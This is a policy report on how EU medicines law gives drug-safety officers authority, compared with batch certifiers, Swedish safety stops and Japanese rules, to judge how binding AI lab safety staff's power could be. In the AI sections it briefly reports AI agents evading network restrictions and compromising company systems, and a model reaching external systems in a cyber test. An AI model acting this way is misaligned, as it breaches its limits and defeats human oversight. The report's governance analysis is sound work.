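# Giving AI Lab Safety Staff Binding Authority: Lessons from the EU's Drug-Safety Officer

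## What drug-safety officers and AI safety staff do

Any company that sells a medicine in the European Union must name a person to take charge of monitoring the medicine's safety. This person is called the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, usually shortened to QPPV. Pharmacovigilance means collecting and assessing reports of harm from medicines, and acting on them. The company chooses and pays the QPPV, who monitors the company's own products.

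Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety staff in a similar position. These staff test new models for dangerous abilities, write up the risks and advise on whether a model is fit to release. Like drug-safety officers, they are paid by the company they check. But their job is based mostly on company policy, whereas the drug-safety officer's is set out in statute.

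### How a medicine gets its licence

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a marketing authorisation, a licence from a regulator, before anyone may put a medicine on the market. The company that obtains one, called the marketing authorisation holder, is legally responsible for marketing the product and remains so even if it appoints a representative.

To get the licence, a company has to show that the medicine's benefits outweigh its known risks. Laboratory studies come first, followed by trials in people. *From laboratory to patients* (2025), a booklet from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), describes the usual sequence of trials as 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands.

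Those numbers are too small to catch rare harms. If a side effect strikes one person in 10,000, even a trial with 30,000 participants has about a 5% chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 30,000), and few trials are nearly that large. Trials also tend to leave out people who have other illnesses or take other drugs, many of whom will use the medicine once it is on sale. So the regulator approves a medicine knowing that the evidence is incomplete, and later monitoring is meant to fill in the rest.

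Europe learned this from thalidomide, a drug that many women took for nausea in pregnancy in the 1950s and 1960s and that caused severe birth defects. *Navigating a transforming landscape*, a review of drug-safety physicians' work, describes the disaster as pivotal in shaping drug-safety practice. Schemes for reporting suspected reactions followed, and *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* dates the first European directive on medicines to 1965.

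### What happens to a report of harm

European Union law defines an adverse reaction as "a response to a medicinal product which is noxious and unintended". A reaction counts as serious if it kills the patient, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability, or is a birth defect.

Patients, carers, doctors and pharmacists can report suspected reactions. A good report gives the patient's age and sex, the medicine and its batch number, the dose, how long the treatment lasted, other drugs and illnesses, and whether the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the medicine. A report alone doesn't prove that the medicine caused the reaction. EMA gives the example of a new blood-pressure drug whose users complain of headaches, which people with high blood pressure get anyway. Regulators therefore check whether the headaches start soon after the first dose,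 stop when treatment stops, come back when it resumes and get worse at higher doses. They also compare how often people report headaches with this drug and with others. A pattern that deserves a closer look is called a safety signal.

According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the EU's database of suspected drug reactions received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, including follow-ups. The agency's own team examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its expert safety committee assessed only 60 confirmed signals, some of which came from national regulators. An assessment can lead to continued monitoring, a new warning on the leaflet, a restriction on who may take the drug, suspension of the medicine, or cancellation of its licence.

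Regulators share this work with the company, which must run its own monitoring system, evaluate everything it learns about the risks of its products and take appropriate measures. Someone inside the company therefore has to judge whether a complaint is serious and whether a few similar complaints amount to a pattern, and those judgements can reduce the company's sales.

### Why the law wants a name

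European Union law requires the company to have a QPPV "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The QPPV must live and work in the Union and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the monitoring system. The company must give regulators the QPPV's name and contact details.

The reasons for naming one officer are mostly practical. A large company can spread a duty across its medical, legal and regulatory departments until each assumes another is responsible. If three liver injuries are reported to three national offices in the same month, each office may file its case correctly without anyone connecting the three. A named officer is responsible for connecting them, and the regulator knows whom to call if that doesn't happen.

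Naming one person as responsible risks making that person a scapegoat. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) address this danger in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control over frontier AI. They want a named person behind every consequential decision at an AI company so that responsibility isn't lost in a committee, but they don't want one person to take the blame for a whole institution's failure. EU medicines law strikes a similar balance, since the company remains legally responsible for safety monitoring whoever its QPPV is.

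### What safety staff do at a frontier developer

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. The daily work behind these policies is easiest to see in job advertisements. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this work preparedness. Its *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role involves forecasting risks and working out plausible ways a model could cause disaster, such as by helping someone plan a biological attack or by escaping human control. Colleagues then build capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do these things. The *Data Scientist, Preparedness* role covers the safeguards and the monitoring meant to detect problems early.

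A head of preparedness, a post that OpenAI advertised in December 2025, is senior to them. The duties listed in OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* include making sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions".

Some of this work closely resembles drug monitoring. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, treats side-effect reporting as a model for monitoring AI after release, because in both fields most incidents are minor but a few are severe and need a fast response. An episode at OpenAI in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that AI agents under internal training and evaluation got around network restrictions between May and July and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after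 an audit in July, much as the first few headaches reported by a drug's users may not be recognised as a signal.

However, a QPPV works mainly on products that already have a licence, whereas AI safety staff are supposed to give their view before release. Even that may be late. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, possibly without ever reaching the public. A check made only at launch would miss anything that went wrong earlier.

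### The same conflict of interest

A drug company makes money by keeping its medicine on the market with as few warnings as possible, while the QPPV's job is to find reasons to add warnings or withdraw the medicine. A frontier AI developer has a comparable interest in releasing its models and is under greater time pressure. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a company that uses its best models to automate its own research pulls further ahead of its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In September 2026, the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

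Safety staff face this pressure in their own jobs. OpenAI wanted a head of preparedness whose tests would hold up across "rapid product cycles", and who was good at shipping high-quality work "on tight timelines". Quartz reported that the job paid $555,000 plus equity, which would give the holder a stake in the company whose launches they might have to oppose. Even someone who sincerely wants safe products will find it easier to class an incident as minor when the alternative is to delay a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked towards.

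If a QPPV fails to persuade the company, a regulator can still suspend the medicine. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. More therefore depends on AI safety staff than on a QPPV.

### Five degrees of authority

Companies describe their safety staff as "overseeing", "owning" or "guiding" decisions, but staff described in these terms can have very different amounts of power. It helps to distinguish five degrees.

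1. To advise. The officer gives an opinion, and the decision-makers are free to reject it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject what it recommends.
2. To be consulted. The company has to seek the officer's input before it decides, although it may then decide the other way. In the 2012 draft of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, the QPPV's authority should extend to giving input into risk management plans, which set out how a company will study and limit a medicine's risks.
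3. To be answered in writing. The company must follow the advice or record why it did not, which is a comply-or-explain duty. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something close to this for AI laboratories: after a serious failure, a public review would ask whether anyone had answered the warnings in writing.
4. To sign off. The step cannot lawfully go ahead without the officer's signature. No batch of finished medicine can be released in Europe until a "qualified person" has certified it, as PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains. (This batch certifier holds a different job from the QPPV, in spite of the similar title.)
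5. To stop. The officer can halt something that is already running. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and nobody may punish them for it.

The difference between the power to sign off and the power to stop matters more for AI than for drugs. The usefulness of a required signature depends on when it is required. If it is required only for public release, a company could use a model internally for months before anyone had to sign. An officer with the power to stop could act at any stage, but only if they noticed the problem in time.

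Even the top two degrees may fall short of a veto, which is a power to stop a decision that the officer's managers cannot lawfully override. The officer's signature is only a formality if a manager can get a more obliging colleague to sign instead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is hard to place. Its Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions", which seems to be a power to sign off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of such policies, gave the company credit for the post but found it unclear whether the officer was an independent check or one of the people making the decision.

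### What authority is not

Expertise helps safety staff make informed objections, but it doesn't give them the authority to make anyone act on those objections. The person who designed a test for biological risk, for example, may understand the result better than anyone else at the lab and still have no say in what happens next.

Seniority is more easily mistaken for binding authority, because senior people usually do get their way. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of preparedness would be "determining when additional safeguards or deployment restrictions are required", which a reader could easily take to mean that this person can hold back a launch. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision with the company's leadership. High rank gets the officer a hearing with those leaders but not the power to overrule them, whereas the Toyota worker can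 stop the line with almost no rank.

Responsibility is a duty to see that something gets done. The QPPV is responsible for the monitoring system, but the draft EMA guideline refers to "sufficient authority to influence" the company's monitoring work and the quality system around it. That is much less than authority over whether the medicine stays on sale. Many safety jobs are flawed in this way, making people responsible for an outcome without giving them the power to bring it about.

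Accountability means having to explain a decision afterwards and face consequences for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the explanation alone answerability, and reserve accountability for cases where the explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a penalty. They write that if a record of who decided what can change nothing, "the name is decoration". An executive who overrules a warning and never has to account for it has authority without accountability. A safety officer may instead be held accountable without having authority, by taking the blame for a launch that they opposed and could not prevent.

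### The question

Frontier developers sometimes pause their own work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a cyber test. It also reported that the company planned to prepare another version of its framework. Because OpenAI itself chose to pause, the case is weak evidence about what would happen if a safety officer wanted a pause and the chief executive did not.

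Safety staff need authority most when the chief executive disagrees with them, and medicines law has had to plan for that case. The question is which legal features would keep a release blocked after the chief executive has heard an employee's objection and rejected it, and would also let that employee keep their job. The candidates are the officer's legal standing, a power to block, independence from commercial pressure, the reporting line (whom the officer answers to, and who sets their pay and tenure), personal liability, and outside enforcement.

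## What EU law gives the drug-safety officer

A directive creates the post of QPPV, a regulation obliges the company to give the QPPV some authority, and a guideline describes what that authority should amount to in daily work. Most of the practical powers are in the guideline, which is the only one of the three without legal force.

### Which rules bind

Article 104(3) of Directive 2001/83/EC requires companies to have a QPPV and makes the QPPV responsible for the company's monitoring system. It contains nothing about the QPPV's authority, rank or independence. A directive binds the EU's member states, which then write its contents into their own law. Romania put the duty to have a QPPV into its Law 95/2006, and Germany has a version in its Medicines Act.

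The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) goes further and applies directly to companies. *Article 10 Management of human resources* requires the company to give the QPPV "sufficient authority to influence" both the monitoring work and the company's quality system, which is the set of procedures, training, records and checks that keeps the monitoring reliable. Under Article 2(1), the company must also demonstrate the QPPV's authority in its master file, the document that describes its safety-monitoring system to regulators.

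The guideline, Module I of EMA's good pharmacovigilance practices, took effect in July 2012. Romania's medicines agency, NAMMD, adopted it through *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013), which has the final text as its annex. The guideline uses "shall" for duties set by legislation and "should" for advice on how to carry them out.

The difference between *shall* and *should* affects what a regulator can enforce. A company *shall* ensure that the QPPV has sufficient authority, and *should* therefore give the QPPV authority over the master file. A company that withheld authority over the file would not have broken a specific rule, so an inspector would have to argue that the QPPV's authority overall was not "sufficient", a term neither article defines.

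### What the company must provide

A company needs a QPPV before it sells any drug. Under a 2010 amendment to the directive, which EU Monitor reproduces, a licence application must include proof that the applicant has one and list the member states where that person lives and works.

The QPPV must know drug-safety work in theory and practice but doesn't have to be a doctor. If the QPPV lacks basic medical training, the company must provide help from someone who has it and document that help. The company must also write a job description for the QPPV and show the post on an organisational chart.

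The master file must describe the QPPV's responsibilities in a way that demonstrates "sufficient authority over the pharmacovigilance system". It must also include a short CV, contact details and the arrangements for cover when the QPPV is away. The company must make the file available on request, so a regulator who doubts that a QPPV has real influence can at least check what the company has claimed. But the company writes the description itself, so it could describe the officer as having broad authority and still ignore the officer in practice.

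Audits are a better test. The company must have its monitoring system audited regularly by people who are not directly involved in the work they check. The audits must cover compliance with Article 10 and therefore, at least in principle, whether the QPPV has enough authority. Under Article 104(2) of the directive, the company must then put a note of the main findings in the master file and prepare a plan to correct the faults. It may remove the note only after fully carrying out the corrections.

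Article 12 of the regulation, which the text that NAMMD adopted restates, also requires the company to keep records that would let someone later work out how it investigated a safety concern, and when and how it reached a decision. The company must keep documents about a medicine for at least ten years after the medicine's authorisation ends. If a QPPV raises a concern and the company rejects it, there should therefore be a record of the rejection, which could easily outlast the QPPV's employment. This comes close to a comply-or-explain duty, but managers do not have to reply to the QPPV's argument or say why they disagree.

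### What the guideline adds

Under the guideline, the QPPV must be a natural person, which a footnote defines as "a real human being", not a corporation. Each monitoring system can have only one QPPV. A large company may run separate systems, such as one for vaccines and another for over-the-counter products. One QPPV may serve several systems or companies if that person can meet all the obligations. The QPPV may also live and work in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area but not the EU.

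The most valuable power is probably access to information, because a company can most easily avoid an awkward objection by keeping the officer ignorant. The company should make sure that the QPPV can obtain everything "the QPPV considers relevant", so the officer, not a manager, judges relevance. The guideline mentions emerging safety concerns, finished and ongoing clinical trials, and information from business partners. The QPPV should also be able to get data from the company's adverse-reaction database at any time. If that requires a database specialist, the company should account for this in its out-of-hours support.

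The QPPV should have enough authority over the monitoring system and the master file "to implement changes to the system", rather than only recommend them. For instance, if call-centre staff are recording fainting fits as minor complaints, the QPPV should be able to change the procedure. The QPPV should also be able to verify that the master file is accurate and current.

Under the guideline, the QPPV should be able to trigger an audit "where appropriate". Managers should also tell the QPPV about scheduled audits and share the plan for correcting any problems found. This gives the QPPV some leverage, because an audit prompted by the QPPV's suspicion can lead to a written finding in the master file, which regulators may ask to see. Under the directive, managers cannot remove that note until they have fixed the problem. The guideline's weakness is that it doesn't settle who decides when an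 audit is appropriate.

Its wording on risk management plans is less consistent. In one passage, the QPPV should be able "to provide input into" these plans, which is a right to be consulted. In another, the QPPV's responsibilities should include "having sufficient authority over the content" of the plans, which sounds like a right to decide. If a QPPV wanted a plan to include yearly liver tests and the marketing department objected, the QPPV could cite the second passage and the marketing department the first, and neither passage settles who would prevail.

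Companies also run safety studies on medicines that are already on sale. A protocol sets each study's design in advance, and that design can determine whether the study finds anything. A study that follows patients for six months will miss a harm that takes two years to appear. The QPPV should be "involved in the review and sign-off" of these protocols if the study takes place in the EU or belongs to a risk management plan agreed there. This is the closest the QPPV comes to having a power to sign off, but being involved in a sign-off does not rule out someone else making the final decision.

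The QPPV should be regulators' single contact point on safety monitoring, available 24 hours a day, and a contact point for inspections. In March 2023, for example, the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) sent a questionnaire to the QPPV of every company with an authorisation for a human medicine in the Netherlands, as its *Risk assessment questionnaire* describes. It uses the scores to decide which companies to inspect first. The QPPV should also make sure the company answers regulators' questions fully and promptly and submits correct and complete data.

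Under the guidance, a company that plans to buy another company or one of its medicines should notify the QPPV as early as possible in due diligence. The QPPV should also see the parts of the contract that deal with safety data and "have the authority to request amendments". Since anyone can request amendments, the practical value of this provision is that the QPPV sees those parts of the contract.

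### When the company disagrees

Suppose a QPPV believes that a sleeping pill causes dangerous heart rhythms in older patients and wants the company to stop selling it while they investigate. The chief executive thinks the evidence is too weak.

The QPPV has a right to be consulted on decisions about the product, but has stronger powers over how the company monitors it. They can call for the old trial data, search the database for similar cases and ask for an audit. They can also change how the company follows up its reports, so that staff ask every patient who fainted about heart disease. They should have a say in any warning that the company proposes to regulators. But the directive, the regulation and the guideline give them no veto over sales, so they cannot stop the next shipment. A batch certifier in the same company could refuse to release a defective batch.

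The QPPV's best recourse is the regulator. Besides answering regulators' questions, the QPPV should give them "any other information relevant to the benefit-risk evaluation" of a medicine. Sending the heart-rhythm cases to the authorities is therefore part of the QPPV's job, not a leak, even if the chief executive would have preferred to wait. The company itself has a binding duty to tell regulators about new or changed risks. If the evidence persuades regulators, they can suspend the medicine whether or not the chief executive agrees.

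This seems a reasonable arrangement as long as a competent regulator is available. A public body decides whether to withdraw a medicine, and it can weigh the harm of losing a useful drug and has no sales to protect. The arrangement also keeps the company responsible. If the QPPV could veto a product, the company might treat the lack of a veto as proof that the product was safe. Under the present rules, the ultimate responsibility "always remains with the marketing authorisation holder". The drawback is that patients keep taking the drug while regulators assess the evidence, and the QPPV has to keep working for a company they have just embarrassed.

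None of the three texts bars a company from dismissing a QPPV for doing the job, or even requires it to have a good reason. The company must give regulators the QPPV's name and should report a change, so they will learn that a QPPV has gone. But the replacement doesn't need their approval, and the company doesn't have to explain the change. Ordinary employment law covers the QPPV in the same way as other staff. The guideline comes closest to the subject when it recommends that upper management motivate staff through "trust and freedom to speak and act with responsibility".

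The QPPV also has no guaranteed line to the chief executive. The organisational chart must show where the post sits, but a chart that put it four levels below the board would meet that requirement. The passage on the QPPV in EMA's draft mentioned only a job description. The final version added the chart, which lets a regulator see if the post ranks low. Managers should also make sure that the company has some process for passing safety concerns upwards, but the company decides how far up they go.

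The QPPV also has no right to a budget. Under the guideline, managers are responsible for ensuring adequate resources. An officer with full authority to change the monitoring system may need six more staff to do so, but someone else decides whether to hire them.

### Hiring a QPPV from outside

The guideline expressly allows a company to subcontract parts of its safety monitoring, including the role of the QPPV, and contractors sell this service. IQVIA's *Why more pharma companies are outsourcing their EU QPPV function* (2025) advertises benefits including lower overheads, faster "market readiness" and round-the-clock cover. The page shows which benefits a supplier expects to appeal to customers, and independence isn't prominent among them, though a sales page is not evidence of how well outside QPPVs work.

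The arrangement makes sense for a small company with two products, which may not have enough work for a full-time specialist. Using an outside QPPV could strengthen or weaken the role's authority. An outside QPPV with twenty clients can afford to lose one, and doesn't depend on the client's managers for promotion. But a client can end a contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee, and the contractor's own managers want to keep the client. A QPPV who is rarely in the building may also miss hearing a colleague mention that complaints are up.

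A company that subcontracts work keeps full legal responsibility for it, including for the completeness and accuracy of the master file and for ensuring that an effective quality system covers the contracted work.

### What changed in February 2026

In July 2025 the European Commission revised the 2012 regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466*, which tightened the rules, particularly on audits and subcontracting. Most of the changes applied from 12 February 2026.

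A company's audits must now, taken together, cover all its safety-monitoring activities over a defined period, so it can no longer audit only its well-run departments. Contracts with outside firms must describe who does what, set out any exchange of safety data, and require the firm to accept audits by the company and inspections by regulators. A contractor may not subcontract the work without the company's written consent. The company must audit its contractors, and regulators may inspect them, even if an old contract lacks the new clauses.

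Under the last of these rules, a company that outsources its QPPV must audit the firm that supplies the QPPV, even though the QPPV oversees the company's monitoring system. The audit will catch a contractor that gives one person too many clients. It also gives a company that dislikes its QPPV's conclusions a legitimate reason to scrutinize that person's work, though regulators have a right of inspection, so the company's view need not be the only one.

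Companies may find the new duties hard to apply. The law firm Sidley reported uncertainty in *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance Rules* about which outside firms count as subcontractors and whether a company has to audit all of them directly. Sidley also expected some service providers to resist.

Other changes relaxed the rules. Companies used to have to record any deviation from their safety procedures in the master file until they had resolved it, but now they have to record only major or critical ones. They also no longer send regulators a separate form for each validated safety signal, and Sidley noted that they should instead handle signals through their own internal process. Both changes cut paperwork, but they also leave slightly more to the company's judgement, such as whether a deviation counts as major, and therefore to whatever influence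 the QPPV has there.

The European Commission did not amend Article 10 or the part of Article 2 that deals with the QPPV, so after thirteen years the standard is still "sufficient authority to influence". The Commission may have thought the wording adequate, or the question may not have come up. The recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of the regulation, discuss audits, subcontractors and databases at some length but don't mention the QPPV.

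### Germany's graduated-plan officer

Member states can add to the EU's minimum, and Germany has done so in a few respects that bear on authority. Section 63a of its Medicines Act requires a *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, or graduated-plan officer, named after the German authorities' staged plan for responding to drug risks. In *Graduated plan officer*, the federal medicines regulator, BfArM, treats the post as equivalent to the QPPV. The same person may hold both posts, but the company must notify the authorities of the German one separately.

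The German post covers more companies and more problems. Firms that distribute a medicine under their own name need an officer even if another company holds the licence. The officer must systematically record complaints about products and inform the local authority of any defect that could lead to a recall or an unusual restriction on distribution. The law gives this reporting duty to the officer specifically, so an officer who suspects a contaminated batch doesn't first have to persuade the company that the authority ought to know.

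Germany also regulates the officer's position inside the firm. The state of Hesse's health authority lists its conditions in a leaflet, *Merkblatt Stufenplanbeauftragte/r gemäß § 63a AMG* (Hessisches Landesamt für Gesundheit und Pflege, 2024). The officer must be independent of the units that sell and distribute medicines, and the company must prove it, for example with an organisational chart. The authority also requires a direct telephone number that works day and night, and does not accept a switchboard. The EU texts on the QPPV have no equivalent of the rule on sales units. The German rule may be a little less strict than the leaflet suggests, since a footnote in a trade association's model job description states it with *soll* (should), whereas the Hesse authority lists it as a requirement.

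The officer must personally sign a declaration for the Hesse authority, consenting to the appointment and confirming that they can do the job and have sufficient powers. Under the EU regulation, the company describes the QPPV's authority. A German candidate can refuse to sign until the company has put the powers in writing. This leverage is useful but brief, because the candidate signs at the start, when they want the job and nobody has yet overruled them.

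The company must also notify the authorities in writing before it changes the officer, or without delay if the change was unforeseen. Failing to do so is an administrative offence. It is also an offence for anyone other than the notified person to act as the officer, so a company can't quietly hand decisions to a more agreeable colleague. Several people may share the post if the company separates their responsibilities clearly. But a company that follows these rules can still replace an officer it finds inconvenient.

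*Stellenbeschreibung Stufenplanbeauftragter* (2013), a model job description for an imaginary firm from the trade association BAH, shows what a company might offer voluntarily. The officer reports directly to the management and may take all necessary decisions within their legal responsibilities, but needs a managing director's consent before any decision that would cost more than the budget allows. For difficult cases and major measures, the officer convenes the firm's drug-safety committee and coordinates what it decides. A recall, the largest decision, would surely be both major and expensive, so even under this generous model the officer could not make it alone.

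### The United Kingdom

The UK has its own medicines law but has stayed close to the EU's rules on safety monitoring. Part 11 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 applies to all medicines authorised in the UK. Further rules depend on which of two categories a medicine belongs to, a distinction that comes from the post-Brexit arrangements for Northern Ireland. According to the UK regulator's *Impact of the amended CIR 520/2012 to UK authorised products* (MHRA, 2026), Category 2 medicines follow the EU regulation as amended, while Category 1 medicines follow Schedule 12A, a British text that historically matched the EU regulation but was no longer fully aligned with it after the 2025 changes.

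A company that has Category 1 medicines and holds EU licences should follow the amended EU version for both, so it can work to one set of requirements. Only companies with no EU presence continue to follow Schedule 12A alone, and in February 2026 the MHRA was considering whether to update it. The EU's amendments changed matters such as audits and subcontracts but not Article 10, so they give no reason to think that a QPPV has more authority under one system than under the other.

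### Authority in practice

There is little evidence of how much influence QPPVs have. The UK's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2017–18 describes one case, in which inspectors found that a company had failed to carry out safety measures promised in its risk management plans, had not done monitoring that a national regulator had requested, and had not kept the plans up to date with known risks. They also found that the QPPV lacked adequate oversight of whether the company was keeping these commitments, and they graded the whole finding as critical. The company had a QPPV, as the law requires, but patients still went without the promised safeguards. The finding is equally consistent with a QPPV who neglected the job and one whom colleagues didn't keep informed.

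An Italian national survey, *The evolution of the Pharmacovigilance department in the pharmaceutical industry*, comes closer to the everyday position of safety staff, though it studied whole departments and did not measure the authority of QPPVs. The researchers found room for improvement in how other parts of the company perceive the safety department. This matters because the QPPV's legal power is a power to influence, which depends a good deal on whether colleagues take the officer seriously. The researchers also saw potential for safety departments to align more closely with "business objectives", and treated this as progress. Closer alignment could make colleagues more willing to listen to safety staff, but it could also make safety staff slower to raise an objection that would cost the company money.

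## The power to block a release

A QPPV has a right to influence the company's decisions but cannot keep a medicine off the market during a dispute. Some other employees have a similar power. Drug factories in Europe and the United States have staff who can block a batch's release by refusing to approve it. In Sweden, a nurse or bus driver who serves as a safety representative can halt dangerous work until a government inspector decides whether it may continue.

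### What counts as a veto

Job titles and policy documents rarely show whether an officer's managers can lawfully override a refusal, which is what separates a veto from a weaker power. The answers to four questions do:

- What triggers it? The trigger might be a failed test, a missing signature, or the officer's own belief that something is dangerous.
- What does it stop? It could be one batch, one task, or the whole product.
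- How long does it last? Some blocks expire within a day, and others last until someone fixes the fault.
- Who can lift it? It might be the officer, a regulator, a court or the chief executive.

The last answer decides whether the power is a veto. Suppose a company's policy lets the head of safety block a launch until the chief executive has reviewed the objection. The head of safety can then only delay the launch, because the chief executive can end the block by completing the review. By contrast, a power to hold back a single faulty batch is a veto if no manager can release that batch, even though the rest of the product stays on sale.

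The trigger also determines what happens if the officer does nothing. If a release needs the officer's signature, it waits while they are ill, undecided or still expecting a laboratory report, and they don't have to confront anyone to delay it. An activity that the officer has to step in to stop continues until they do.

### The European batch certifier

Making medicines in the EU requires a licence separate from the one for selling them. Article 41 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires a manufacturer to have the services of "at least one qualified person" (the batch certifier). Before a batch goes on sale, the certifier must confirm in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it as the law and the marketing authorisation require. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

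The certifier can block a batch simply by not certifying it, because uncertified batches cannot lawfully go on sale. Under *Annex 16* (2015), the European Commission's guidance on batch release, manufacturers should also have safeguards that keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock. Separate storage or controls in the stock software, for example, would make it harder for a warehouse manager to ship a batch early.

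The power applies only to individual batches. A certifier who believes the medicine itself does more harm than good has no authority to withdraw it, and has to certify or refuse each batch according to how the factory made it.

A chief executive who lacks the certifier's qualifications cannot sign instead. Certifiers need a relevant degree and normally two years of practical experience in drug manufacturing. PharmTech notes that the experience requirement can fall to one year after a five-year university course and to six months after a six-year one. Certifiers must also register with the national authority or obtain its approval, depending on the country.

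A company can still get around an unwilling certifier in two ways. The directive requires at least one certifier, so a company may employ several and take a refused batch to another. The second certifier has the same legal duty and would be putting their own name in the register, which ought to make them careful, but they may not know that a colleague has already refused. The directive also lets a manufacturer with the right qualifications act as the certifier, so the owner of a small firm may be checking a product that they need to sell.

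### The American quality control unit

The United States gives a similar power to a department within each drug manufacturer. Federal rules require each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" its materials and products (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, as of August 2026). The fuller text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) covers ingredients, containers, packaging, labels, half-finished goods and finished drugs, including drugs another firm makes under contract.

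The unit can therefore act well before release. It can reject a contaminated delivery of powder before anyone presses it into tablets, so the company loses one delivery instead of a month's production. The unit also has authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that staff fully investigated those that did.

The rule doesn't give anyone above the unit the power to reverse a rejection. A separate provision requires the manufacturer to reject any drug that fails its specifications, so a more compliant head of quality would still have to reject it. But the company chooses the unit's members, and no regulator has to approve the head of quality. An American chief executive can probably replace a stubborn head of quality more easily than a European one can replace a stubborn certifier.

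Like the EU's drug-safety officer, Boeing's certifying employees held a legal power while working for the company they checked. They approved aircraft work on behalf of the American aviation regulator. In both systems, the employer can still put pressure on the person who signs.

### Stopping work in Sweden

Swedish safety representatives are workers, usually appointed by a union. Under the Work Environment Act, they can halt work that puts someone's life or health in serious and immediate danger. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's guidance, *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, explains the procedure.

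The representative must tell the employer in writing that the work has stopped and why, even if they have already said so aloud. If the employer agrees there is a danger, the two try to fix it together, and work resumes when the representative agrees it is safe. An employer who disagrees calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next. The authority then either bans the work or allows it to resume at once. Either party has three weeks to appeal to a court.

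The employer cannot lift this pause alone, so it is a real veto while it lasts, though a much more temporary one than the certifier's. The representative can use their own judgement to impose it, and an outsider decides whether that judgement was sound.

The Act also lets a representative halt work that an employee is doing alone, where the ordinary requirement of an immediate and serious danger doesn't apply in the same way. They can also stop work that breaches a ban the authority has already imposed. Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), a paper workers' union form for recording a stop, reproduces the statute, which frees representatives from liability for any damage a stop causes. A representative who halts a paper mill by mistake doesn't have to pay for the lost paper. The form also has a place for management's view.

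Using the power can still put a representative's job at risk. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, describes a safety representative at Ericsson Components who lost their job after disobeying a supervisor and later received substantial damages. Eurofound explains that disobeying a supervisor is normally a serious breach of an employment contract, but a representative may do it to stop an imminent danger. If there is time, they should first try to contact management.

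Employers disputed 112 stops in 2025, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's annual report for that year. The stops were most common in health and social care, education and transport, and the usual reasons were threats and violence or the indoor environment.

| Year | Stops that employers disputed | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
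| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

Over the five years there were 484 disputes and 230 inspections. In many of the cases without an inspection, the authority got the two sides to agree on a solution, and in some it decided from documents and telephone calls. The figures leave out every stop that the employer accepted. They also don't show how often the authority sided with the representative, which would be the best available measure of whether representatives use the power well. Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp*, an October 2026 news item, reported more than 1,000 disputes over a longer period.

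### Japan's written opinion

Japan's medicines law, the PMD Act, has a comply-or-explain duty. A company that sells medicines must appoint someone to take overall charge of their quality and safety. When compliance with the law requires it, this officer must give the company a written opinion, which the company must respect. Under amendments passed in 2019, the company must also record what it did in response or why it did nothing.

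Because "respect" does not mean "obey", the rule cannot stop the company from proceeding once it has written down its reasons. The company itself decides whether those reasons are good. The duty's value is the written record, which an inspector or a court may read later.

The law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025) reports that manufacturing misconduct, mainly by generic drug makers, continued after the 2019 amendments, and that Japan amended the law again in 2025 to strengthen companies' internal governance. The government evidently thought the existing duties were not enough, though the written-opinion rule may still have prevented some misconduct.

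One of the new measures applies to the directors who receive the officer's opinion. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the authorities can now order a company to replace a director responsible for its pharmaceutical affairs (a "responsible officer") who leads illegal acts or fails to remedy them. They can do this if it is particularly necessary to prevent a health hazard. Companies must also appoint a quality assurance manager.

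### Forty-eight hours before launch

Suppose a company's head of safety learns, 48 hours before a product launch, that the product has failed a test. The chief executive has seen the result, considers the failure trivial and wants to go ahead.

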